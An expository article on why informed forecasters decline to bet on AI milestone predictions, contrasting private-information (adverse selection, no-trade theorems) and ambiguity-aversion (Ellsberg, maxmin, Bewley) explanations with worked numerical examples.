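# Why informed experts decline to bet on AI forecasts: private information and ambiguity aversion

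## What it means to refuse a bet

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often publish forecasts of when it will reach some level of ability. Many state them as probabilities, such as a 30% chance that AI will pass a given milestone by 2030. Readers who disagree sometimes offer a bet, but forecasters often decline, even those who know the field well and go on defending their number. Since the 1920s, economists, statisticians and philosophers have used bets to measure how strongly a person believes something, and they have had to explain why people refuse bets that their own stated beliefs make attractive. One explanation is that the forecaster fears the other side knows more. Another is that the forecaster dislikes betting when the probability itself is unclear. Which explanation applies affects what a reader may conclude from an expert's refusal and how to design a prediction market,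 where people trade tickets that pay out if some event happens.

### How a bet measures belief

Suppose a ticket pays its holder $1 if AI passes the milestone by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. The betting price is what a buyer pays for that ticket, so a price of 0.30 means 30 cents. The ticket's expected value to a person is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by the probability that person gives it. For an expert who gives the milestone a 30% chance, that is 0.30 × $1 + 0.70 × $0 = $0.30. A price equal to the expected value is fair, because over many such bets the expert would expect neither to gain nor to lose. Someone who sells the ticket is betting against the milestone, since the seller keeps the price but owes the buyer $1 if AI passes the milestone in time. The person or mechanism on the other side of a bet is the counterparty.

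In the late 1920s Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently reversed this reasoning and inferred a person's beliefs from the prices the person accepts. In de Finetti's version, as *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains, a person's probability for an event is the highest price P they will pay for a ticket worth S if the event happens, divided by S. Someone who will pay up to $30 for a $100 ticket gives the event a probability of 30%. The method needs no record of similar past events, so it applies to a single election or invention as well as to a coin toss.

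The resulting numbers behave like probabilities because a person whose prices violate the laws of probability can lose money for certain. Suppose the expert will pay $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if the milestone is reached, and $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it isn't. A counterparty could sell the expert both for $1.10 and pay back exactly $1 whatever happens. To avoid this loss, the expert has to choose prices that add up to $1. De Finetti called prices coherent if they rule out a certain loss, and proved that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the ordinary laws of probability.

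The person also needs a reason to name an honest price. Gillies (2000) describes one way to provide this in the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*. A psychologist asks a subject to name a price, and only afterwards decides whether the subject will buy or sell at that price, and for how large a stake. A subject who expected to buy would name a low price and one who expected to sell would name a high one, so a subject who does not know which it will be has to name the price that seems fair. The stake should be small relative to the subject's savings but large enough to make the subject think. Ramsey worried that small stakes would distort the results because people are reluctant to bother about trifles, but Gillies thinks that a suitable stake usually exists. De Finetti tried the method on his students, who named prices for Italian football results. He let the porter join in, and the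 porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

### An expert who will neither buy nor sell

Now suppose the expert who gives the milestone a 30% chance turns down offers from two strangers. The first offers to sell the expert tickets on the milestone for 25 cents each. Each ticket has an expected value of 30 cents, so the expert should expect to gain 5 cents a ticket, or $50 on a thousand tickets. The second offers to buy tickets from the expert for 35 cents each. The expert should expect to pay out 30 cents on each of these, which is again a gain of 5 cents.

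As evidence of belief, these refusals contradict each other. A person who will not buy at 0.25 should think the milestone is at most 25% likely, and a person who will not sell at 0.35 should think it is at least 35% likely. No probability meets both conditions, and the expert's published 30% meets neither. Ordinary risk aversion explains little here, because it matters less as the stake shrinks. Someone who would never put $10,000 into tickets at 0.25, for an expected gain of $2,000, might still put in $10 for an expected gain of $2.

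On LessWrong, an online forum with a culture of betting on beliefs, the usual advice is that a person should either take a proposed bet, to make money on average, or change their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. The expert who keeps the 30% and declines both offers does neither, though the advice allows for exceptions, such as doubt about whether the loser will pay. In *Bets and updating*, a post on the same forum, Rischel (2019) warns that people who accept too many bets lose money to others with better information, and that people who adopt the other side's probability as soon as anyone offers them a five-cent bet are very easy to fool.

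### One bad price, a range of prices, or no bet at all

Some refusals need no special explanation. Suppose a critic challenges the same expert to back the milestone at even odds, paying 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the milestone is met. An expert who believes the 30% forecast should decline, because the bet is worth 30 cents to them. A bystander learns only that the expert puts the chance below 50%. Even a public refusal reveals little more than this when the challenge names one price and one side.

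An expert who refuses both strangers' offers, declining to buy at 0.25 and to sell at 0.35, will presumably also refuse to buy or sell at any price in between. The economist Stephen Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, defines this pattern as one in which a person will bet on an event at favourable enough odds, will bet against it at favourable enough odds, and will do neither over some range in between. Economists call this range a bid-ask spread, after the separate prices at which dealers buy and sell; a plainer name is refusal range. Our expert might buy at 0.15 or less and sell at 0.50 or more, which leaves a refusal range 35 cents wide with the published forecast inside it.

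Other people will not bet at any price. They would refuse to buy a ticket on the milestone at one cent or sell one at 99 cents. They may have a refusal range from 0 to 1, or a reason unrelated to the odds, such as an employer's rule against gambling. In either case, their stated probability cannot explain the refusal, just as it cannot explain a narrower refusal range. Finding out whether an expert refuses every price or only some requires offering several prices for both buying and selling.

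### Ramsey's and de Finetti's reservations

On the standard reading of de Finetti, people will always take either side of a bet at the price that matches their probability, so there should be no range of prices at which they refuse both sides. His procedure always produces a price because it requires the person to name one. An expert can decline a stranger's offer, however, and both founders of the method saw that a real offer might do more than measure an opinion.

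Ramsey thought the method fundamentally sound but added, in a passage Morris quotes, that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion". If an offer to sell at 0.25 makes the expert wonder what the stranger has seen, the expert may no longer believe the 30% estimate that the offer was meant to test.

In a footnote added in 1964 to a 1937 paper, de Finetti wrote that the people who accept someone's bets may have better information, or may even know how the event turned out. He thought that handling this would require game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A student who bet on football against the porter would have faced this problem. Gillies's psychologist could cause it too. The psychologist keeps the subject honest by picking a side after hearing the price, which is harmless only if the psychologist knows no more about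 the event than the subject does. A better-informed psychologist would buy when the price was too low and sell when it was too high, and the subject would lose on average both ways.

The idea goes back at least to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who observed in 1924 that a large bet in poker makes the other players think the bettor has a good hand, so the bet changes the judgement it is about. Morris also quotes an example from a 1983 statistics textbook. Someone in a room full of meteorologists announces that the chance of rain tomorrow is 95%, and they all rush forward waving money. Most people would want to reconsider. Morris thinks they would want to even if the meteorologists had already shared all their data, because expertise in reading the data is also a kind of information. An AI expert is more like one of the meteorologists than the person who made the announcement, so the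 example explains the expert's refusal only if the expert suspects that the counterparty knows something even a specialist does not.

### Ellsberg's two urns

The other explanation rests on the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known (as with a fair coin), and ambiguity, where they are unknown. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921. Ramsey, de Finetti and later the American statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have eliminated it, since anyone who has a fair price for every bet has a probability for every event. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg replied in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that in some situations many reasonable people make choices from which no probability can be inferred.

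One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in a mix the participant does not know. The participant bets on a colour, draws one ball at random and wins $100 if it matches. Ellsberg first asked people whether they would rather bet on red or black for each urn, and they typically did not care. He then asked which urn they would rather use to bet on red, and which to bet on black. Most people chose the urn with the known mix both times.

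Let r be the probability that such a person gives to drawing red from the unknown mix. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red means that r is less than 1/2. Preferring it for a bet on black means that 1 − r, the probability of black, is less than 1/2, so r is greater than 1/2, but r can't be both. The AI expert's two refusals led to the same sort of contradiction, and we can use tickets to show the exact connection.

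Suppose a person will pay at most 0.40 for a $1 ticket on red from the unknown mix and, seeing no difference between the colours, at most 0.40 for a ticket on black. Selling a red ticket at 0.60 has the same result as buying a black one at 0.40, since both gain 60 cents if the ball is black and lose 40 cents if it is red. So this person will buy red at 0.40 or less, sell it at 0.60 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. The two buying prices add up to only 0.80, which would be incoherent in de Finetti's sense if the person were also willing to sell at those prices. A counterparty could then buy both tickets for 0.80 and be certain to collect $1. The person avoids this certain loss by refusing to sell either ticket for less than 0.60.

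Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical choices to colleagues, several of them leading economists and statisticians. A small minority preferred the unknown mix, and some people, including the economist Paul Samuelson, chose as a single probability would require. Many people whose choices violated Savage's axioms kept those choices after seeing the contradiction and thinking it over, including Savage himself. Seeing a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn, half of them red, made people only somewhat less reluctant to draw from it. Ellsberg also considered the suspicion that the experimenter had rigged the urn. He argued that a participant can take this into account when estimating r, and that one who is equally happy to bet on red or black has judged the reasons for suspecting each colour to be balanced.

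For Ellsberg, ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of a person's information, and on how far the sources agree. It can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence or opinions conflict. His examples of matters likely to seem ambiguous include the results of research and development. These are also the subject of an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Economists usually cite de Finetti against Knight, but according to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, he accepted that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is relevant when people sensibly disagree about how probable an event is.

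### The two main explanations

Private information is evidence about the outcome that only one party to a bet has. An expert who suspects the counterparty has some will take an offer to sell at 0.25 as a sign that the milestone is less likely than 30%, and an offer to buy at 0.35 as a sign that it is more likely. Neither bet then looks profitable. Morris built a model in which people who only want to maximise expected value can have a refusal range for this reason.

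Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, beyond what a person's best-guess probabilities justify. An ambiguity-averse expert might have a best guess of 30% but consider anything from 15% to 50% reasonable, and judge each bet by whichever end of that range is worse for it. The expert would then buy only at prices that would be good if the probability were 15%, and sell only at prices that would be good if it were 50%. The expert would refuse the prices in between even if the counterparty knew nothing about AI.

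## The first view: the other side may know more

An expert who does not mind unclear probabilities and only wants to make money on average may still turn down a bet that looks profitable. The bet can go ahead only if somebody else wants the opposite side, and that person may know more. Economists worked out the implications between the 1970s and the 1990s. Their strongest results show that, under some conditions, rational people should never bet with each other.

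### People who differ only in their evidence

Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. The paper proves that the report creates no chance to speculate, even though it changes what the trader thinks grain will be worth, provided that the traders had already made every worthwhile exchange before it arrived. A farmer who wanted to insure against a poor harvest, for example, would already have done so. Anyone who still wants to trade can only be hoping for an advantageous bet, and one side's gain is the other's loss. When everyone else agrees to the terms, at least one person infers that accepting them would be a bad deal, and withdraws. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark about refusing to join any club that would accept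 him.

A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing their private evidence, and two people with the same prior have a common prior. If neither likes risk for its own sake, they have no reason to bet with each other before seeing their evidence. The theorem implies that they still have no reason to afterwards, however much the evidence makes their opinions differ.

An example from Milgrom and Stokey shows how many steps the reasoning can take. In a version adapted to an AI milestone, Ann and Ben agree beforehand that one of five situations holds, with the probabilities in the table, but each will learn only part of the truth.

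| Situation | Probability that it holds and AI passes the milestone | Probability that it holds and AI misses it | What Ann learns | What Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Someone proposes a bet in which Ben pays Ann $1 if AI passes the milestone and Ann pays Ben $1 if it doesn't. The true situation is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4. Across those two rows, the probability of a pass totals 0.20 and that of a miss totals 0.10, so she gives a pass a probability of 2/3. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3. Across those rows a miss is twice as likely as a pass, so he gives a miss a probability of 2/3. If each considers only their own evidence, both should accept the bet.

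A little suspicion doesn't stop them from betting. Ann works out that Ben would accept in situation 3. He would also accept in situation 4, because he would know only that the situation is 4 or 5, and a miss is then slightly more likely than a pass (0.25 against 0.20). So she learns nothing from his acceptance and still wants the bet. Ben reasons the same way about her.

The bet falls through once each considers what the other's yes reveals. When Ben knows it is situation 1, he refuses, because AI will probably pass. So if Ann learns "1 or 2" and Ben says yes, they must be in situation 2, where she has one chance in four of winning, and she should refuse. By the same logic, Ben should refuse whenever he learns "4 or 5". In situation 3, Ann has learned "3 or 4" and knows that Ben would refuse in situation 4. If he says yes, they must be in situation 3, where the chances are even. She can expect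 no gain on average, so even a slight dislike of risk makes her refuse.

*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models a conversation between two people about a bet. If they share a prior and each knows what kinds of evidence the other could have seen, discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. *Agreeing to disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a related theorem. If two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

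Real people rarely meet these conditions in full. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists assumptions that Aumann's proof needs but that are not stated in his theorem, such as common knowledge of which prior the two people share. The results still hold when people make some errors in handling information. Geanakoplos (1989) worked out which ones, and found that ruling out bets takes stricter conditions than ruling out open disagreement.

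The common prior is the larger difficulty for AI. Forecasters who have read the same papers still give very different timelines, which suggests that they started with different priors. Milgrom and Stokey's proof allows different priors, but only if the traders agree on how to interpret new evidence and have already traded until their original differences left nothing more to gain. Two forecasters who have never bet with each other don't meet the second condition.

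### People who start from different opinions

Morris asked how much of this caution remains when the priors differ. In his main example, an outsider sets the price of a bet on an event. An optimist considers betting for the event and a sceptic against it, and each knows the other's prior. Each then sees a private signal, and they answer yes or no at the same time. The bet takes place only if both say yes.

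The signal is a number s between 0 and 1 that tends to be high if the event will happen and low if it won't. Its probability density is 2s if the event will happen and 2(1 − s) if it won't. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3. Someone who sees the signal s multiplies their odds by s/(1 − s), so a signal of 0.5 changes nothing and a signal of 0.75 triples the odds.

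In one example, an optimist has a prior of 75%, a sceptic has a prior of 25%, and the price is 0.50, which means even odds. An optimist with signal s who ignored the sceptic's signal would accept the bet whenever 3 × s/(1 − s) was at least 1, which means whenever s was at least 0.25. A sceptic who ignored the optimist's signal would accept at any signal up to 0.75.

But the optimist's answer matters only if the sceptic also says yes, which happens only when the sceptic's signal is below 0.75. The probability of that is 0.75² = 0.5625 if the event will happen and 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 if it won't. The sceptic's yes therefore multiplies the optimist's odds by 0.5625/0.9375 = 0.6, lowering them from 3 to 1.8. At those odds the optimist needs a signal of at least 0.36. The sceptic makes the matching calculation and now says yes only up to 0.64. The sceptic's yes is then stronger evidence against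 the event, so the optimist's cutoff rises again, to 0.41 and then to 0.45.

Both cutoffs settle at one half. A sceptic who accepts only on a signal below 0.5 does so with probability 1/4 if the event will happen and 3/4 if it won't. The sceptic's acceptance therefore divides the optimist's odds by three, from 3 to 1, so the optimist should accept only on a signal that favours the event. By the same reasoning, the sceptic should accept only on a signal against it. Neither can do better by changing their own cutoff.

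To find how often they bet, suppose the event will happen. The optimist's signal is above one half with probability 3/4, and the sceptic's is below it with probability 1/4. Given the outcome the signals are independent, so both people accept with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or about 19%. If the event won't happen, the two fractions change places and the product is the same. Had both ignored what the other's acceptance reveals, the figure would have been 15/16 × 9/16 = 135/256, or about 53%. The same sums for other pairs of priors, again at a price of 0.50, give these results:

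| Priors | How often they bet if both ignore the other's acceptance | How often they bet if both allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 30% | never |
| 70% and 30% | 45% | 3% |
| 75% and 25% | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 10% | 80% | 75% |

Changing the price would not help the pair at 60% and 40%. In this example no bet occurs at any price unless the optimist's prior odds are more than four times the sceptic's. Theirs are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of only 2.25. To see where the four comes from, call the optimist's cutoff a and the sceptic's cutoff b. A person whose signal is exactly at their cutoff is just willing to bet, so two equations must hold:

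optimist's prior odds × a/(1 − a) × b/(2 − b) = odds implied by the price

sceptic's prior odds × b/(1 − b) × (1 + a)/(1 − a) = odds implied by the price

The last fraction on each left-hand side is the evidence provided by the other person saying yes. Setting the two left-hand sides equal eliminates the price and shows that the ratio of the optimist's prior odds to the sceptic's is (1 + 1/a) × (1 + 1/(1 − b)). Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, each bracket is greater than 2, so the ratio is greater than 4.

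On these numbers, an AI expert with a prior of 30% would bet only with people whose priors were below about 10% or above about 63%. A published forecast is not a prior, because it already includes any private evidence the forecaster has. The factor of four depends on the particular signals Morris chose, but equal priors rule out betting for any signals in his model.

A person's betting price can therefore differ from their belief. If the optimist at 75% sees a neutral signal of 0.5, they still believe 75%, but they will pay the sceptic no more than 0.50 for a ticket worth 0.75 on that belief. They also will not bet against the event at any price, so their refusal range against this sceptic is 0.50 to 1.

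Expertise can widen the range of odds at which a person declines to bet. Morris considers someone whose signals become more informative in general, but who receives a neutral signal that leaves their opinion unchanged. The counterparty knows that they face a better-informed opponent and becomes choosier about which bets to accept. The counterparty's acceptance is then more worrying, so the better-informed person requires better odds to bet on either side. An expert may therefore bet less than an amateur with the same opinion, simply because other people know about the expertise.

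### When better odds make a bet less attractive

Morris found that people may not become keener on a bet as the price moves in their favour if evidence comes in discrete signals. In his example, a buyer has a prior of 5/6 for an event and a seller has a prior of 1/2. Each sees either a good signal or a bad one. A good signal has a probability of 2/3 if the event will happen and 1/3 if it won't, and these probabilities are reversed for a bad signal. The buyer sees a bad signal, which halves the buyer's odds from 5 to 2.5, equivalent to a probability of about 71%.

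The buyer accepts at a price of 0.70. The seller would sell at that price after either signal, since even a good one raises the seller's probability only to 67%, so the buyer learns nothing from the seller's willingness to sell. The buyer refuses at 0.60, even though the ticket is ten cents cheaper. A seller with a good signal would not sell at that price, so a willing seller must have seen a bad one, which halves the buyer's odds again, to 1.25, or a probability of about 56%. At 0.55 a willing seller must still have seen a bad signal, but the buyer accepts because the price is now below that probability.

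Morris has to assume that signals vary smoothly to get the usual pattern, in which a person refuses bets within one continuous range of prices and accepts them on either side. A small change in price then drives away only a few potential counterparties. If signals don't vary smoothly, an AI forecaster who refuses a critic's improved offer might still have accepted a worse one.

### Accept the bet or change your mind

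The LessWrong advice to accept a bet or change one's mind suits a firm offer from a particular person. Once a stranger has offered to sell the expert tickets at 0.25 and can't withdraw, the expert has already learned all they can from the offer. An expert who still gives the milestone more than a 25% chance should expect to profit from buying, and one who doesn't has changed their mind. It is inconsistent to refuse out of suspicion but keep the 30% forecast, because a suspicion strong enough to justify refusing should also lower the forecast to 25% or less.

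The expert needs only a small change of mind to refuse a slightly favourable price. An offer to sell a ticket at 25 cents brings the expert's estimate down from 30% to 25% if the expert thinks the offer about 1.3 times as likely when AI will miss the milestone as when AI will pass it. Offers from many strangers would meet that standard. The ratio has to be nearly 4 for a ticket at 10 cents and about 42 for one at 1 cent, so fear of private information explains refusing slightly favourable prices much more easily than refusing every price. It also cannot explain refusing both offers when one stranger will sell a ticket at 25 cents and another will buy it at 35, because the expert could accept both and keep ten cents whatever AI does.

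Posting a price is different, because the expert learns something only if someone accepts it. Suppose the expert offers to buy tickets at 0.25 from anyone. Of 1,000 readers, 20 know how the milestone will turn out, and another 10 will sell a ticket for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as enjoying a bet. If AI is going to pass the milestone, only those 10 will sell. If AI is going to miss it, the 20 informed readers will sell too. A sale is therefore three times as likely when the ticket is worthless, so a sale lowers the expert's odds that AI will pass from 3/7 to 1/7, or from a probability of 30% to 12.5%. The expert would be paying 25 cents for tickets worth 12.5 cents on average.

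This is adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract mostly people who know that it is bad for whoever made it. To break even, the expert would have to post a buying price of about 0.12 and, by the same calculation, a selling price of about 0.56. The expert therefore refuses to trade at any price between the two, while still believing 30%. This is consistent, because the expert has not yet met anyone who wants to trade. Morris's optimist likewise refuses at 0.60 before hearing the sceptic's answer, and can go on believing 75%.

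If a critic quotes a price and lets the expert choose the side, the expert may still suspect that the critic knows which side is better, because the critic can predict the choice from the expert's published forecast. If the forecast is 30% and the critic offers to buy or sell at 0.25, the critic knows that the expert will choose to buy. The critic can predict the choice at any price except 0.30, where the expert expects to gain nothing from either side.

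The size of a bet and the motive of the person offering it also affect how much someone can learn from the offer. Rischel thinks it is usually safe to assume that someone offering a large bet is reasonably well informed. He also describes a case in which the accept-or-change rule fails even for a particular person's offer. Two superintelligent predictors can foresee how someone will respond. One mainly wants money, and makes only offers that the person will accept and lose. The other mainly wants to mislead, and makes only offers that the person will refuse while shifting their belief in the wrong direction. If the person doesn't know which predictor is making the offer, they do best to refuse it and keep their belief. A commenter replied that predictors that good would foresee this response and not bother to make an offer. Human critics can't predict people so well, though some want to influence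 opinion more than they want to win money.

Bookmakers fear informed bettors but also want to learn from them. They therefore limit these customers to small stakes and move their odds in the direction of the bets, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern described in another comment on the post. An AI forecaster could do the same by accepting a $10 bet from a well-informed critic and revising the forecast toward the critic's view.

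### Are people too fond of their own judgement?

The economist Truman Bewley rejected the idea that people don't bet because each suspects the other of having secretly learned more. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper first circulated in 1986, points out that under the standard theory, two people with the same aims and the same information who would make different decisions must have different priors, and so should want to bet with each other. Disagreements over joint decisions are common, yet bets are uncommon outside casinos and racetracks. Bewley doubted that suspicion explains this, because most people seem to think too highly of their own decisions to be put off by it. He proposed unclear probabilities as the explanation instead.

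*No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007) reports an experiment that supports him. In it, 86 Princeton students played 20 rounds of a trading game. In each round a seller owned an asset that a buyer could acquire, and each privately saw a number from 0 to 100. The asset was worth the same to both players. Depending on the session, its value was the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers. One player's gain was always the other's loss, so fully rational players would never have traded. The students traded between 16% and 32% of the time. On the trades they made, sellers lost money on average in five of the six versions of the game. They would have made a profit if buyers had ignored their own numbers when deciding whether to buy. Players saw each other's numbers after every round, but Carrillo and Palfrey found little sign of learning.

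If people generally overlook what a counterparty's willingness to bet reveals, they should bet too much, but the puzzle about AI forecasters is that they bet too little. This makes it hard to explain all refusals by suspicion, though less so when the person refusing is an expert with a public forecast. A computer paired the students at random, whereas a critic who offers a bet has chosen to come forward, so the expert is more likely to wonder what the critic knows. Experts can also think highly of their own judgement and still be cautious. The expert who posted a price in the earlier example believed that 980 of 1,000 readers knew nothing extra about the outcome, and still had good reason not to buy at 0.25. Morris requires only that a person give some probability to the counterparty knowing more, which he thinks is a weak requirement.

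This explanation works better for near-term forecasts than for distant ones. Employees of an AI company may know the results of unreleased models, so someone who bets on next year's milestone may be betting against an insider. Nobody has that kind of inside knowledge about a milestone in 2045. An expert betting on such a distant date can only suspect that the counterparty reads the public evidence better, and reading that evidence is the skill experts are most likely to trust in themselves. Bewley's objection is therefore most convincing for distant forecasts.

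The size of a disagreement matters too. In Morris's example, two people with priors of 90% and 10% bet three times in four, even though each fully allows for what the other may know. If two forecasters that far apart refuse to bet, either each believes the other has much stronger private evidence than Morris's signals provide, or they have some other reason.

### Caution as a habit

Suspicion does not directly explain the choices in Ellsberg's experiment, because participants could bet on either colour from either urn. If someone offered to sell you a ticket on red from the urn with the unknown mix, you might well infer that it held few red balls. A free choice of colour gives no such hint, and Morris accepts that people who thought this through would have no strategic reason to avoid the unknown urn.

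Morris suggests that they may be following a sensible rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. The rule is that anyone who asks for odds at which you would bet either way is probably about to exploit you. People who follow it in markets and everyday dealings avoid many losses, but they then carry it into a laboratory where nobody can exploit them. Morris compares it to the mental shortcuts identified by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which work well in many situations but mislead people in others. Experimenters have since tested the idea by changing who could know or influence the contents of the urn.

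Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, defend a similar explanation, which they trace to the economist Roger Myerson and others. They go further than Morris in arguing that the Ellsberg choices are mistakes. They count a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed. Ellsberg's evidence seems to count against them by that standard, since Savage and many others kept their choices after seeing the contradiction. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think these people had not seen enough of the consequences, which become clear only when decisions come in stages.

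One of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples uses an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Before learning anything about the ball drawn, a person can spend $3 for the chance to win $10 if it is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bet on black or red for a $10 prize. Someone with the typical Ellsberg preferences who plans in advance and keeps to the plan will bet on black if they saved the $3 and on red if they spent it. Yet the spending decision is already in the past when they bet, and their evidence about black and red is the same in both cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect that most people would be embarrassed to let a past expense decide which colour they bet on.

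If Morris is right about the rule of thumb, an AI expert might refuse a bet out of habit even when the counterparty clearly has no special knowledge. The refusal would look like ambiguity aversion, but the habit would have come from experience with better-informed opponents. Reassuring the expert about the counterparty might not change the decision.

Morris admits that hidden information could explain almost any refusal to bet, and he suggests a test. If a person's refusals make sense only when the counterparty is assumed to have different secret knowledge each time, true ambiguity aversion is the better explanation. Suppose an expert won't buy a bet on an AI milestone from a critic, because the critic must know that AI will miss it. If the expert then refuses to sell the same bet to the critic, because the critic must know that AI will reach it, private information is no longer a believable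 reason.

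## The second view: the probability is too unclear to bet on

An expert who is certain that the person offering a bet knows nothing extra may still refuse it if the evidence does not single out one probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next object is toothpaste all seem arbitrary, and more computing power would not help anyone choose between them. Elga defends single probabilities, but many philosophers think a reasonable person should have a range here, perhaps from 10% to 80%.

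The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years' time or how soon a new invention will become obsolete. A long AI timeline is a forecast about an invention that does not exist yet. An expert might think the evidence about a milestone in 2045 fits any probability from 10% to 60%, and publish 30% only because a survey required one number. Buying tickets at 0.25 would then mean betting on a figure the expert never had much faith in. In *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, their review of the economics, Epstein and Schneider (2010) argue that people with poor information would be irrational to act as though they were much better informed.

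### Judging a bet by its worst reasonable probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, turned this idea into a rule for making decisions. They replaced the single probability with a set C of probabilities that the person takes seriously. If f is an option and u(f) is how much the person values its possible results, the value of the option is

J(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

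where E_P is the expected value calculated with the probability P. The person works out the option's expected value under every probability in the set, keeps the lowest answer, and then picks the option whose lowest answer is highest. This is the maxmin rule.

Suppose an expert considers any probability from 10% to 60% reasonable for a milestone and judges each bet by its lowest expected gain, with stakes small enough to measure value in money. If the probability is p, buying a ticket that pays $1 if the milestone is reached brings an expected gain of p − q, where q is the ticket's price in dollars. The lowest expected gain is 0.10 − q, so the expert buys only below $0.10. Selling the ticket brings an expected gain of q − p, which is lowest when p is 60%, so the expert sells only above $0.60. Not betting has an expected gain of zero under every probability, so the expert declines to bet at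 prices between $0.10 and $0.60.

| Price of the ticket | Worst expected gain from buying | Worst expected gain from selling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.55 | buy |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.35 | refuse |
| 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.25 | refuse |
| 0.70 | −0.60 | +0.10 | sell |

This calculation doesn't depend on the published forecast of 30% or on who the counterparty is. The expert would refuse to trade at 0.35 even if the counterparty were a machine with no private information and the expert could choose either side.

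Economists soon applied the idea to financial markets. In the standard theory, an investor choosing between cash and one uncertain asset stays out at exactly one price. Below it the investor buys, and above it the investor sells short, which means selling a borrowed asset in the hope of buying it back for less. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, showed that an investor who dislikes unclear probabilities stays out over a whole range of prices. They used probabilities that need not add up to 1. In the example above, the expert would pay at most 0.10 for a ticket on the milestone and at most 0.40 for a ticket against it. These add up to 0.50, and the shortfall from 1, also 0.50, is the width of the price range in which the expert refuses to bet.

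Ordinary risk, such as wider price swings, makes a cautious investor buy less of an asset, though still some, provided its average return is known and favourable. But if the average return could be anything from −2% to +4%, an investor who uses the maxmin rule assumes −2% when considering buying and +4% when considering selling short, and so does neither.

Some critics call the maxmin rule paranoid. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set need not contain every logically possible probability. Someone facing Ellsberg's unknown urn might consider only probabilities of red between 1/3 and 2/3, although the urn could hold 100 red balls or none. They also describe a milder rule, which takes a weighted average of the expected value under a best guess and the expected value in the worst case. Suppose an expert has a best guess of 30%, gives the worst case a weight of 0.2, and lets the worst case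 be any probability from 0 to 1. The expert will buy at up to 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and sell from 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44. The width of the refusal range equals the weight on the worst case, so the expert would have to ignore the best guess completely to refuse at every price.

However, outsiders can't easily tell why an expert's refusal range is wide. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a more cautious person has a larger set of probabilities, so the same range could come from an expert who thinks the evidence is very poor or from one who thinks it is only patchy but hates being wrong.

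New evidence can widen the range of probabilities. In a thought experiment that Epstein and Schneider describe, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to add a black or a white ball to an urn. The urn also holds either two or six other balls, half of them black, and you don't know which. At first, the probability that the added ball is black is exactly 1/2. After you draw a black ball from the urn, that probability rises to 2/3 if there were two other balls, or to 4/7 if there were six. An AI expert is in a similar position when a model does well on a new test and nobody knows how closely the test tracks the milestone. An expert using the maxmin rule would treat the result as weak evidence when considering a bet on the milestone, and as strong evidence when considering a bet against it.

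### Having no preference and staying put

Bewley, who doubted that suspicion keeps people from betting, also used a set of probabilities. In his theory, a person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set, instead of judging each option by its worst probability. If some probabilities favour one option and some favour the other, the person has no preference between them. Bewley calls such preferences incomplete. He also assumes inertia, meaning that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

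For someone who has nothing riding on the milestone, this gives the same refusal range as before. Buying at 0.25 is a good deal if the probability is 60% and a bad one if it is 10%, so the expert has no preference and does nothing. Two such people will bet with each other only if the lowest probability one considers is higher than the highest the other considers. An optimist whose range is 50% to 80% and a sceptic whose range is 5% to 40% could agree on any price between 0.40 and 0.50. If the optimist's range started at 35% instead, no price would suit them both, even though their published forecasts could be as far apart as 57.5% and 22.5% if each published the middle of their range.

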